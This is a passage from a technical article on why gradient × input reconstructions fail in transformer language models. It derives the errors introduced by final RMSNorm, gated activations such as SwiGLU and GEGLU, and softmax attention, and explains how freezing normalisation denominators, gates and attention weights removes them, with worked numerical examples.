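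*Forward Pass Domain Adaptation* found more mixed results for a training method that doesn't pass gradients between layers. Its approximate gradients had unstable sizes without the correct normalisation Jacobians and the floor of 0.5. However, adding the Jacobian of the normalisation before the feedforward block gave no benefit, or slightly destabilised training, in four of the six model families, including Llama. Both sets of experiments test whether the derivatives help a network learn, not whether they help explain it. Freezing the denominator to explain a trained network doesn't alter its weights.

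### The final normalisation of a language model

In a pre-norm transformer, skip connections carry the residual stream past the normalisation in each block. Some models, such as Gemma 3 and OLMo-2, also normalise the output of the feedforward block before adding it back, and some normalise queries and keys. But no skip connection bypasses the final normalisation, so the whole residual stream passes through it.

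This puts a strict limit on the reconstruction of the whole network, which can be derived from the RMSNorm formula without measurements. Let h be the final vector in the residual stream, and let the network's output be f = γ ⊙ h/r, the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies. Dividing each entry of f by the corresponding entry of γ, assuming none is zero, undoes the gain and gives u = h/r.

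With ε negligible, the squared entries of u always sum to d. Kan and colleagues express this geometrically: the output f lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on γ. The length of u is therefore √d for every prompt. Differentiating u·u = d with respect to any input entry xⱼ gives

2 u · ∂u/∂xⱼ = 0.

Every derivative of u is perpendicular to u. The reconstruction of u is the sum of these derivatives, each multiplied by its input entry, over all entries of all token embeddings. It is therefore perpendicular to u as well. Since γ is constant, the reconstruction of u is simply J(x)x with the gain undone. In terms of the original output,

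Σₖ fₖ (J(x)x)ₖ / γₖ² = 0.

The argument assumes nothing about h except that h is differentiable and nonzero, so it applies to any depth, type of attention or activation function. After the gain is undone, the ordinary reconstruction is at right angles to the true output at every input.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the error is the squared length of the output u plus the squared length of its reconstruction. The error is therefore at least as long as u, so predicting zero for every entry would be at least as accurate as using the ordinary Jacobian.

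Suppose the network below the final normalisation computes the earlier function (x₁x₂, 3x₁ + x₂). At (2, 3), its output is h = (6, 9) and its Jacobian reconstruction is (12, 9). RMSNorm with a gain of one turns h into u = (0.78, 1.18). The projection removes the part of (12, 9) that points along h, and dividing the rest by r ≈ 7.65 gives (0.54, −0.36). This reconstruction is perpendicular to u, and its error is 110 per cent of u's length.

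The remaining vector measures how the direction of h changes when all the embeddings grow together. If h only became longer, the reconstruction would be zero. It would be zero even if every layer below the final normalisation reconstructed its own output perfectly, because h would then have degree 1. The reconstruction can therefore be nonzero only if some earlier part of the network departs from degree 1.

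Keeping ε makes the angle between the reconstruction and the output, after dividing out the gain, very slightly different from a right angle. If the final layer is a LayerNorm, the learned bias has to be subtracted before dividing by the gain. With an uneven gain, the reconstruction and the output may not be perpendicular until the gain is divided out, so the error can be less than 100 per cent. For instance, with a gain of (1, 3), an output of (1, 3) could have the reconstruction (−0.8, 2.4), an error of 60 per cent.

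The limit also applies to the whole output vector, not to each score calculated from it. In the numerical example, a score equal to the first entry of u is 0.78 and its reconstruction is 0.54, which looks like a moderate error. A score equal to the second entry is 1.18, but its reconstruction is −0.36, which has the wrong sign.

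## Gated activations count the input more than once

Normalisation makes the reconstruction too small, but the gated units of the feedforward block usually make it too large, because the input both supplies a signal and moves the gate that multiplies it. For Swish on its own, the reconstruction is up to 28 per cent too large when the input is positive, and it can have the wrong sign when the input is negative. For a SwiGLU unit with a wide-open gate, the reconstruction is about twice the output. These figures are for reconstructing each unit's output from its own input, which in a pre-norm transformer has already passed through a normalisation layer.

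### Swish

Swish multiplies a number a by its own sigmoid:

s(a) = aσ(a).

*Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) proposed this function and named it SiLU. *Searching for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) reached nearly the same formula through an automated search over combinations of simple functions, and named it Swish. The best functions in that search often fed the raw input into the last operation along with a transformed copy. When that operation is multiplication, as in Swish, the input enters the product twice.

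The derivative of σ(a) is σ(a)(1 − σ(a)), so the product rule gives

s′(a) = σ(a) + aσ(a)(1 − σ(a)).

Multiplying by a and taking out the factor aσ(a) gives the reconstruction:

a·s′(a) = s(a)[1 + a(1 − σ(a))].

The bracketed term is the multiplier, the factor by which the reconstruction differs from the output. For a homogeneous function, the multiplier always equals the degree, but for Swish it varies.

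| a | Output s(a) | Reconstruction a·s′(a) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.033 | 0.133 | −3.97 |
| −2 | −0.238 | 0.182 | −0.76 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.072 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.928 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 2.182 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 4.967 | 5.133 | 1.03 |

The multiplier peaks at about 1.28 and then falls back towards 1. For large positive a, the sigmoid is almost flat and close to 1, so Swish returns its input nearly unchanged.

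Golden describes Swish as homogeneous of order 1. This is true only if the sigmoid is held fixed, as Golden goes on to do. When the sigmoid varies with a, doubling a from 1 to 2 multiplies the output by 2.41.

The reconstruction exceeds the output by a²σ(a)(1 − σ(a)). *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) derives the same term for the SiLU layers of Mamba, a family of sequence models that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. The paper shows that gradient × input violates conservation at such a layer whenever this term, multiplied by the derivative of the final output with respect to the layer's output, is not zero.

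The excess is the same for a and −a, and it peaks at about 0.44 near a = ±2.4. At a = −5 the multiplier is −3.97, but the excess is only 0.166 because the output there is only −0.033.

### The sign reversal

As a decreases from 0, Swish falls to a minimum of about −0.28 at a ≈ −1.28, as Elfwing and colleagues note, and then rises back towards zero. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the reconstruction is zero and the offset is the whole output. When a is below −1.28, both the slope and a are negative, so their product, the reconstruction, is positive while the output is negative.

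For example, scaling a from −2 to −2.2 raises the output from −0.238 to −0.219, which matches the positive sign of the reconstruction.

Activation functions in trained networks do receive negative inputs. Ramachandran and colleagues plotted the inputs to Swish in a trained image network, ResNet-32, and found a large percentage of them between −5 and 0, an interval mostly below −1.28. For language models, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports neurons that depend on weakly negative gate inputs, where the multiplier is still positive but less than 1. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) examines a small group of neurons, in models such as Llama and Pythia, whose inputs are far from normally distributed, with the departure concentrated among negative values. A ReLU would output zero for all of these negative inputs,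 although Swish is often thought of as a smoothed ReLU.

### GELU and ReLU

GELU replaces the sigmoid with Φ(a), the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) arrives at aΦ(a) by multiplying the input by a random 0 or 1, with probability Φ(a) of a 1, and taking the average. Its derivative, as *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) sets out, is Φ(a) + aφ(a), where φ is the bell-shaped density of the normal distribution. Multiplying by a and dividing by aΦ(a) gives the multiplier

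1 + aφ(a)/Φ(a).

It is 1.29 at a = 1, −0.53 at a = −1 and −3.75 at a = −2. The sign reverses closer to zero than for Swish, at about a = −0.75, because Φ falls towards zero faster than the sigmoid does. The excess, a²φ(a), is also smaller, staying below 0.3.

GELU has no degree under any definition. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that scaling GELU's input by λ is never equivalent to multiplying its output by a fixed number, except when λ = 1.

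ReLU has the same general form as both functions. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) writes ReLU, GELU and SiLU alike as a·g(a), where the gate g lies between 0 and 1 and never decreases as a grows. For any function of this form the multiplier is

1 + a·g′(a)/g(a).

The 1 comes from the signal, and the remaining term comes from the gate changing with the input. The gate of an active ReLU unit stays at 1, so the unit's multiplier is exactly 1.

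Ramachandran and colleagues' version of Swish, aσ(βa), has a parameter β that controls the steepness of the gate. At β = 0 the function is a/2, and as β grows without limit it approaches ReLU. Both extremes have degree 1. Between them the multiplier is 1 + βa(1 − σ(βa)), which changes sign at a ≈ −1.28/β, so a larger β only moves the error to inputs closer to zero. When they trained β in an image network, the learned values spread between 0 and 1.5 with a peak near 1, so training did not push the gates towards either extreme.

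Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes scores backwards from the output one layer at a time, avoids the extra term. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that one common variant, ε-LRP, is the ordinary chain rule with the slope of each activation function replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For Swish that ratio is σ(a), so ε-LRP gives the same result as freezing the sigmoid. The multiplier is the slope divided by this ratio. For ReLU the slope and the ratio are equal, which is why LRP reduces to gradient × input in networks with piecewise linear activations if the calculation includes the biases, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed.

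### Products of two signals

A gated feedforward unit computes two linear functions of the input vector x, a = w·x, which enters the gate, and c = z·x, which the gate multiplies. Here w and z are learned weight vectors. Without an activation function, the unit's output is the product ac. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) study layers of these bilinear units in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* and report competitive performance.

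The gradient of ac with respect to x is cw + az. Multiplied by x, it gives

c(w·x) + a(z·x) = ca + ac = 2ac.

The reconstruction is exactly twice the output, as it was for x₁x₂, because the terms cw and az each account for the whole product.

With w = (1, −1) and z = (1, 1), the bilinear unit computes (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) = x₁² − x₂². At x = (2, 1), its value is 3, its gradient is (4, −2), and the reconstruction is 4·2 − 2·1 = 6.

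SwiGLU applies Swish to the first factor, so the unit is s(w·x)(z·x). Its gradient is s′(a)c w + s(a)z, and multiplying by x gives

a·s′(a)·c + s(a)·c = s(a)c[2 + a(1 − σ(a))].

The c factor contributes one copy of the output to the reconstruction, and the Swish factor contributes the output times the multiplier derived earlier. In the example, a is 1 and c is 3, so the output is 2.193. The gradient is (3.514, −2.052), and the reconstruction is 4.976, or 2.27 times the output.

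*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compares several units of this kind as transformer feedforward layers, all without bias terms. The table gives their multipliers, none of which depends on c.

| Unit | Value | Multiplier | a = 5 | a = 1 | a = −1 | a = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | σ(a)c | 1 + a(1 − σ(a)) | 1.03 | 1.27 | 0.27 | −0.76 |
| Bilinear | ac | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
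| ReGLU | ReLU(a)c | 2 | 2 | 2 | output 0 | output 0 |
| GEGLU | GELU(a)c | 2 + aφ(a)/Φ(a) | 2.00 | 2.29 | 0.47 | −2.75 |
| SwiGLU | s(a)c | 2 + a(1 − σ(a)) | 2.03 | 2.27 | 1.27 | 0.24 |

The original GLU has the same multiplier as Swish because Swish is a GLU in which c equals a. In SwiGLU, the extra copy of the output moves the sign reversal down to a ≈ −2.22.

According to *PowLU* (2026), the output of SwiGLU approaches x² for large inputs, which corresponds to a multiplier near 2. The paper describes this growth as a problem for training because it produces outliers that can exceed the range of low-precision number formats such as FP8.

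Attribution researchers have found this doubling in more than one architecture. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe a "spurious doubling of relevance" at the multiplicative gates of Mamba. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the doubling for the gated feedforward blocks of transformers, both by direct calculation and from Euler's theorem with degree 2. Both derivations first freeze the sigmoid inside Swish, which makes SwiGLU bilinear and the factor exactly 2. The ordinary Jacobian also differentiates the sigmoid, which adds a(1 − σ(a)) to the factor.

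With the sigmoid frozen, halving the gradient at each product corrects the doubling exactly. Arora and colleagues do this directly, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues get the same result by treating half of the product as a constant. Freezing one of the two factors would also remove the doubling, but the scores would then depend on which factor was frozen.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared the sum of the gradient × input scores with the actual output in two trained models, a small Mamba language model that classifies film reviews and a Mamba-based image classifier. Conservation failed severely in both, and the researchers' corrections restored most of it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the gates, because the corrections also covered the SiLU layers, the recurrent component and normalisation. The researchers attribute the remaining error to biases in the linear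 and convolutional layers.

### Why one correction factor is not enough

If every unit in a layer had the same multiplier, the reconstruction would be the output scaled by that multiplier, and dividing by it would recover the output. This works for bilinear and ReGLU layers, where halving the reconstruction gives the exact output. It fails for SwiGLU and GEGLU layers because the multiplier depends on a, which differs between units.

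The third matrix in the block, the down-projection, then adds the units together in different proportions for each output. Suppose that two SwiGLU units have values of 10 and 9, with a = 5 in the first and a = 1 in the second. Their multipliers are 2.03 and 2.27, so their reconstructions are about 20.3 and 20.4. If one output of the block is the sum of the two units and another is their difference, then:

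| | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| True output | 19 | 1 |
| Reconstruction | 40.8 | −0.09 |
| Half the reconstruction | 20.4 | −0.04 |

Halving brings the sum to within 8 per cent of its true value. The difference still has the wrong sign, even though both gates are open and the two multipliers are only 12 per cent apart. Small variations between multipliers cause large errors when the contributions of different units nearly cancel.

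Units with negative gate inputs have multipliers further from 2, but they usually contribute less to the output. Swish never goes below −0.28, so such a unit adds little unless c is large, whereas a unit with a = 5 outputs almost five times c. If units with large positive gate inputs supply most of a layer's output and little of it cancels, the reconstruction would be close to twice the output. It could point in a quite different direction if the layer has many units with moderate gate inputs whose contributions partly cancel.

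### Activation functions in current models

SwiGLU is the most widely adopted gated unit in modern language models, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) adds Google's PaLM and the earlier LLaMA and Qwen models, and notes that SwiGLU and GEGLU did better than feedforward layers with plain ReLU or GELU in Shazeer's comparison.

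According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), the Qwen3 report specifies SwiGLU for its dense models, which use all their feedforward weights for every token. Golden lists the activation of Llama 3.2 as SwiGLU and that of Qwen 3 as Swish, which is the activation inside SwiGLU. The multiplier is therefore 2 + a(1 − σ(a)) for both families.

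Google's Gemma models use GELU in the gate instead. *Cryptanalytic Extraction* tests its method on a Gemma configuration with GEGLU units, and Golden gives an approximate form of GELU as Gemma 3's activation. Their multiplier is therefore close to 2 + aφ(a)/Φ(a), which falls faster than SwiGLU's as the gate input becomes negative.

Some developers have tried an ungated alternative, squared ReLU, which squares the output of a ReLU. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared it with SwiGLU in models of up to 30 billion parameters. The gap in training loss between the two grew to 1 per cent, and SwiGLU was up to 5 per cent slower. Squared ReLU has no separate gate, but it multiplies the ReLU's output by itself, so its multiplier is also 2. This multiplier is the same for every active unit, unlike SwiGLU's, so halving the reconstruction of a squared-ReLU layer without biases gives the layer's exact output.

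## Softmax attention adds a term from the changing weights

An attention head multiplies values by weights, and both depend on the input. The head's reconstruction equals its output plus twice the covariance between the attention scores and the values. This extra term can exceed the output when several tokens share the attention, and it almost vanishes when one token receives nearly all the attention. As with the gated units, the input here is the one the component receives directly.

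### The radial derivative of one head

At one position, a head outputs

y = Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ,

where vⱼ is the value at position j and the softmax computes the weights pⱼ from the scores sⱼ. Multiply every vector that the head reads by t. If the query, key and value matrices have no biases, the queries, keys and values all grow by the factor t. A score is the product of a query and a key, so it grows by t². Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, point out that the gradient of a score therefore counts the input twice, as it does in a bilinear unit.

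The softmax then turns this doubling into a shift of weight between tokens. When the scores change, each weight changes at the rate

dpⱼ/dt = pⱼ(dsⱼ/dt − Σₖ pₖ dsₖ/dt).

At t = 1 each score changes at the rate 2sⱼ. Writing s̄ for the average score under the attention weights, the rate is 2pⱼ(sⱼ − s̄). The values change at the rate vⱼ, so the product rule gives

J(x)x = Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ + 2 Σⱼ pⱼ(sⱼ − s̄)vⱼ = y + 2 Cov_p(s, v).

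The covariance is a vector of the same length as the value vectors. An entry is positive if tokens with higher scores tend to have higher values in that entry. Scaling up the input widens the gaps between the scores, which concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens and moves the output towards their values. The extra term is zero if all the scores are equal, if all the value vectors are equal, or at the first position of a prompt, where the head can attend to only one token.

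Take two tokens with values 1 and −1 and scores 1 and 0. The weights are 0.731 and 0.269, the output is 0.462 and the average score is 0.731. The covariance is

0.731·(1 − 0.731)·1 + 0.269·(0 − 0.731)·(−1) = 0.393.

The extra term is therefore 0.786 and the reconstruction is 1.249, or 2.7 times the output. The table repeats the calculation for other scores.

| Scores | Larger weight | Output | Extra term | Reconstruction |
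|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0 | 0.525 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.786 | 1.249 |
| 3 and 0 | 0.953 | 0.905 | 0.542 | 1.447 |
| 5 and 0 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.133 | 1.120 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 0.002 | 1.002 |

When the scores are nearly equal, the reconstruction is about three times the output. This is because the output is roughly proportional to the score gap (degree 2 in the input) times the values (degree 1), which gives a degree close to 3. The extra term peaks at about 0.90 when the scores differ by about 1.5.

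These ratios depend on the choice of values. With values of 5 and 3 and scores of 1 and 0, the extra term is still 0.786, but the output is 4.46, so the error is only 18 per cent. With values of 3 and 5, the extra term is −0.786 and the reconstruction is too small. The errors in different entries of a head's output can differ in size and sign, so no single factor corrects them all.

### The conservation equation for attention

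Ali and colleagues derive the same term in their Proposition 3.1. They let the queries come from one sequence of vectors, x′, and the keys and values from another, x. They also treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer, so the vectors xᵢ serve directly as the values. Let R(xᵢ) be the gradient × input scores of xᵢ added over its entries, and let f be one number computed from the head's outputs. The proposition is

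Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(s, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ.

Here j indexes the head's output positions, and Covⱼ uses the attention weights at position j. In self-attention the two sequences are the same, so the left side is the total score of the head's input. Taking the dot product of the radial derivative with ∂f/∂y at each position and summing the results gives the same equation.

The proposition assumes that both the scores and the vectors xᵢ have an average of zero under the attention weights at every position. Ali and colleagues make this assumption to keep the equation simple, and their appendix gives a version without it. There, the extra terms from the two sequences are

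E[s(x − E[x])] from the keys, and E[(s − E[s])x] from the queries,

where E is the average under the attention weights. Subtracting the average from either factor is enough to give the covariance, so each term already equals Cov(s, x). The factor of 2 therefore holds without the centring assumption.

The split also shows that half of the excess comes from the query. In the example with scores of 1 and 0, scaling the keys and values while holding the query fixed gives 0.462 + 0.393 = 0.855, and scaling only the query gives the other 0.393. Edin and colleagues halve the gradient at the query-key product to correct the double counting, but this removes only one of the two copies of the covariance.

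### Accurate reconstruction with saturated attention

With scores of 10 and 0, the reconstruction is within 0.2 per cent of the output. Attention is saturated here, meaning the weights barely respond to small changes in the scores. The derivative of the output with respect to the first score is p₁(v₁ − y), or about 0.00009.

The output still depends heavily on that score. Replacing the first token's key with one at right angles to the query would lower the score from 10 to 0, making the two weights equal and moving the output from 1 to 0. The first-order approximation predicts a change of only −0.0009. Almost no derivative passes through the weights, which is why the reconstruction succeeds and this prediction fails. A small offset therefore doesn't show that the head would respond weakly to a different key.

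*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that a token with a small weight α gains a large one only once its score has changed by about log(1/α). In the example, the second token's weight is 0.000045, so log(1/α) is about 10, which is the gap between the scores.

The query has the same problem. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues, 2026) considers a head that reads only earlier tokens, so the current token affects the output only through its query. When every vector is a single number, the derivative of the output with respect to the current token is the variance of the values under the attention weights, times a constant set by the query and key weights. For values of 1 and −1, the variance is 0.79 when the scores are 1 and 0, but only 0.0002 when they are 10 and 0. In higher dimensions, a covariance matrix of the values replaces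 the variance.

The variance is also small when several tokens share the attention but have similar values. Edin and colleagues call the result "attention self-repair" and write the derivative with respect to a score as

∂f/∂sⱼ = pⱼ Σₖ pₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where gₖ is the derivative of f with respect to the weight pₖ. In their example, three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing one of the first two scores moves its weight to the other token, and the output stays at 1. Suppressing both moves the weight to the third token and changes the output to 0. The reconstruction is accurate here as well, although no single token dominates, because the tokens that receive weight all have the same value.

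### Saturation in attribution patching

Saturation causes problems for a method that uses the first-order approximation to find the components responsible for a model's behaviour. The method approximates activation patching, which runs a model on two prompts, replaces one component's activation in the first run with its activation from the second, and measures the effect on the output. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

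Attribution patching instead multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient. This estimates every component's effect with two forward passes and one backward pass in total. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with the true effects in Pythia language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

Attribution patching missed some important components, especially queries and keys. One test used two prompts, one about Barcelona and Spain and the other about Beijing and China. In the largest model, attribution patching gave low estimates for many queries and keys whose true effects were large. For many of these, patching changed the attention weights considerably, which suggests that saturation caused the low estimates.

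Their correction recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key, then multiplies the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the two-token example, the weights change from about (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are the values, 1 and −1, so the predicted change is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which is correct. The prediction is exact for the head because its output is linear in the weights when the values are fixed. The effect on the rest of the network is still a first-order estimate.

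Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes. In the Barcelona test, this correction accounted for most of the improvement. The full method, AtP\*, also addresses a separate problem, in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel and a small error in either one hides the component.

The experiments tested how well the method ranks components, not how accurately it estimates their effect sizes. Kramár and colleagues expected the results to carry over to other model families but tested only Pythia, on a small set of prompts.

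### Later corrections

Other methods compute gradients at several points between the two prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes one that applies integrated gradients to the connections between components, averaging the gradient along the straight line between the prompts' embeddings. In the two-token example, the average derivative as the first score falls steadily from 10 to 0 is 0.1, which correctly predicts a change of −1. In a whole model, however, moving along a straight line through the embeddings may not change the scores steadily, and much of the line can lie in a saturated region. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) chooses the path adaptively to avoid these regions, and reports improvements of up to 17.7 per cent in how faithfully the selected components reproduce the model's behaviour.

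Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that corrections at the patched component are incomplete because most of the error arises later in the network. They add a second-order term that includes the curvature of everything after the patch. Across three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based only on the local curvature gave errors above 750 per cent. That result concerns the second derivative of an activation function, so it doesn't directly test the method of Kramár and colleagues, which recomputes the softmax exactly.

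A single second-order correction doesn't solve saturation either, because the second derivative is also tiny there. In the two-token example, it changes the prediction from −0.0009 to about −0.005, when the true change is −1. Zhang and Wang also propose splitting the change into several steps and recalculating both derivatives at each step. With five steps, the predicted change in the example is −0.90. On Llama 3.1 8B, the five-step version reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82 per cent.

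Edin and colleagues change the gradient by recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which means dividing the scores by a number greater than 1. At a temperature of 5, for example, scores of 10 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. More of the gradient then reaches the scores, but it is no longer the model's true gradient. They chose this change because it approximated the effect of removing several scores together. Combined with a frozen normalisation denominator and halved gradients at products, it gave the best results on a benchmark for locating model components.

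The importance of the attention weights also depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that freezing the attention weights preserved 90 per cent of the effect of replacing a model's whole internal state at the patched location. When the intervention was trained along a chosen direction, much of its unintended effect came through the attention weights, because a learned direction can move an attention score further than an ordinary replacement does.

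### Normalised queries and keys

Some models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, apply RMSNorm to each query and key before computing the scores. This keeps long queries and keys from producing large scores, which can destabilise training. It also removes almost all of the covariance term, because scaling the head's input by t then barely changes the scores. The values still scale by t, so the head has approximately degree 1 and the reconstruction nearly equals its output.

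The small constant ε keeps the term from being exactly zero. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) derives the same reconstructed fraction for queries as for any RMSNorm, ε/(m + ε), where m is the mean of the squared entries. If the queries and keys have a root mean square of 1 and ε is 10⁻⁵, the extra term of 0.786 in the earlier example shrinks to about 0.000008.

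The normalisation acts on each key separately, so the reconstruction is also correct for each token. Scaling one token's vector changes its value vector but not its normalised key and query, apart from the effect of ε. That token's term in the reconstruction is therefore pⱼvⱼ, the same as with frozen attention weights. Individual entries of the token's vector can still receive scores for their effect on the attention weights, but these scores sum to zero over the whole vector.

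Attention can still saturate when queries and keys are normalised. A normalised query or key with d entries has length at most √d, so before any learned scaling a score can't exceed √d in absolute value. For a head with 64 entries, that limit is 8, so two scores can differ by as much as 16, more than the gap of 10 that saturated the two-token example.

Model designers may stop using query-key normalisation. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) tests an alternative called QK-MAP in models of 190 million to 7 billion parameters and reports lower training and validation losses at every size. At one billion parameters, the validation loss was 3.07 with QK-MAP and 3.09 with query-key normalisation.

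### Freezing the query-key denominator

Treating the normalisation denominator as a constant restores the missing reconstruction in the residual stream, but for queries and keys it brings back the full covariance term if the softmax is still differentiated. With their denominators frozen, the normalised queries and keys again behave as degree 1 when differentiated, and the scores as degree 2, so the reconstruction in the example goes back to 1.25. Freezing the attention weights as well prevents this, because no derivative then reaches the queries or keys.

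Zhang, Wang and Lin derive the returning term for the gradient of the training loss. If ε is left out, a query's dot product with its gradient is zero under the true derivatives. Freezing the denominator makes this dot product equal the rate at which the loss would change if all the scores for that query were scaled up by the same factor. Under the frozen rule, lengthening the query therefore appears to sharpen attention, although normalisation cancels the extra length.

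If every query were a separate parameter, this error would have no first-order effect on the normalised queries. But in a transformer, one matrix produces the queries for all tokens, so an update that should only lengthen one query also changes the direction of others. To measure the effect, Zhang, Wang and Lin trained a six-layer language model of 17.65 million parameters, with no learned scale after query-key normalisation. Freezing the query denominators raised the test loss by 0.060 nats per token, which is a rise of about 6 per cent in perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. Freezing the key denominators raised the loss by 0.053 nats per token.

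With frozen query denominators, the query matrix also grew to about four times its usual size, but this growth doesn't seem to explain the higher loss. When the researchers kept only the part of the error that lengthens the matrix, the matrix still grew, but the loss did not measurably change. When they removed that part and kept the rest, the loss rose by 0.074. In models that multiply the normalised queries by a learned number, freezing the query denominators raised the loss by only 0.003, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that included zero.

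## How the errors combine in a whole network, and how freezing removes them

Normalisation shrinks a component's reconstruction to almost nothing, a fully open SwiGLU gate doubles it, and softmax attention adds a covariance term. Multiplying these effects together does not give the whole network's error, because each describes the result of scaling a component's own input, and scaling the embeddings is only sure to scale the input to the first block. Freezing the normalisation factors, gates and attention weights removes all the errors at once, however deep the network is.

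### Why the component errors do not multiply

In a plain chain of homogeneous layers, the degrees multiply. A squared-ReLU layer has degree 2, so two in a row have degree 4, and the reconstruction is four times the output. A single normalisation layer anywhere in the chain brings the total degree to 0.

Skip connections break this rule because they add parts of different degrees. The first block of a pre-norm network turns the embeddings x into

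h₁ = x + B(Norm(x)),

where B is the attention computation. The x that travels along the skip connection has degree 1. The block's own contribution has degree 0 if ε is left out, because B reads only normalised vectors. Applying Euler's theorem to each part gives a reconstruction of 1·x + 0·B(Norm(x)) = x. The embeddings come back in full, and everything the block added is missing. The covariance term doesn't appear either, because the queries, keys and values all stay the same.

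The second block takes h₁ as its input. If every embedding grows by 1 per cent, x grows but the first block's contribution doesn't, so h₁ turns slightly towards x. Normalisation removes the change in length but keeps the change in direction. The second block's output therefore changes, although it would barely change if h₁ itself were scaled.

Let ρ be the rate at which the residual stream changes as all the embeddings grow. This is also the reconstruction of the residual stream. It starts as ρ₀ = x, and each block updates it:

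ρₗ₊₁ = ρₗ + Jₗρₗ.

Here Jₗ is the Jacobian of the block, including its normalisation, evaluated at the block's input vector hₗ. The component formulas give a different product, Jₗhₗ. The two products agree when ρₗ equals hₗ, which is guaranteed only at the network's input.

### A two-dimensional network

Take a network with one token, whose embedding is x = (1, 1), and one block, which normalises the embedding and multiplies it by the matrix W = diag(1, 3). A skip connection adds the embedding back, and a final RMSNorm follows. Both normalisations have a gain of one and no ε. The forward computation is:

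- Norm(1, 1) = (1, 1), because the root mean square is already 1
- W(1, 1) = (1, 3)
- h = (1, 1) + (1, 3) = (2, 4)
- output = (2, 4)/√10 ≈ (0.632, 1.265)

At (1, 1), the ordinary Jacobian of the block's RMSNorm has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). W multiplies the second row by 3 and the skip connection adds the identity matrix, so the Jacobian of h has rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 2.5). Multiplying it by the embedding gives (1, 1), which, as expected, is the embedding without the block's contribution of (1, 3).

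The Jacobian of the final normalisation at (2, 4) has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.2), all divided by √10. The Jacobian of the whole network is the product of this matrix and the Jacobian of h. It has rows (1.8, −1.4) and (−0.9, 0.7), again divided by √10, and the reconstruction is

(1.8 − 1.4, −0.9 + 0.7)/√10 ≈ (0.126, −0.063).

The vector (1, 1) is the sum of (0.6, 1.2), which is parallel to h, and (0.4, −0.2), which is perpendicular to it. The Jacobian of the final normalisation removes the parallel part and divides the rest by √10. The reconstruction is therefore perpendicular to the output, and its error is 100.5 per cent of the output's length.

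The derivatives themselves are correct. Raising the embedding to (1.01, 1.01) moves h to (2.01, 4.01) and changes the output by about (0.00126, −0.00063), which is 1 per cent of the reconstruction.

Now freeze the denominators. The block's denominator is 1, so with that number fixed its normalisation is the identity, and h becomes (I + W)x = diag(2, 4)x. Fixing the final denominator at √10 gives the detached Jacobian, diag(0.632, 1.265). Multiplied by (1, 1), it returns the output exactly. Freezing only one of the two denominators doesn't work:

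| Frozen denominators | Reconstruction | Error relative to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0.126, −0.063) | 100.5% |
| Block only | (0, 0) | 100% |
| Final only | (0.316, 0.316) | 71% |
| Both | (0.632, 1.265) | 0 |

Freezing only the block's denominator reconstructs h exactly, but the Jacobian of the final normalisation then maps that reconstruction to zero because it lies entirely along h. Freezing only the final denominator keeps the embedding's contribution to the output but still omits the block's.

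The size of the ordinary reconstruction also depends on how large the embedding is compared with what the block adds:

| Embedding | h | Output | Ordinary reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | (1.1, 3.1) | (0.473, 1.333) | (0.025, −0.009) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (0.632, 1.265) | (0.126, −0.063) |
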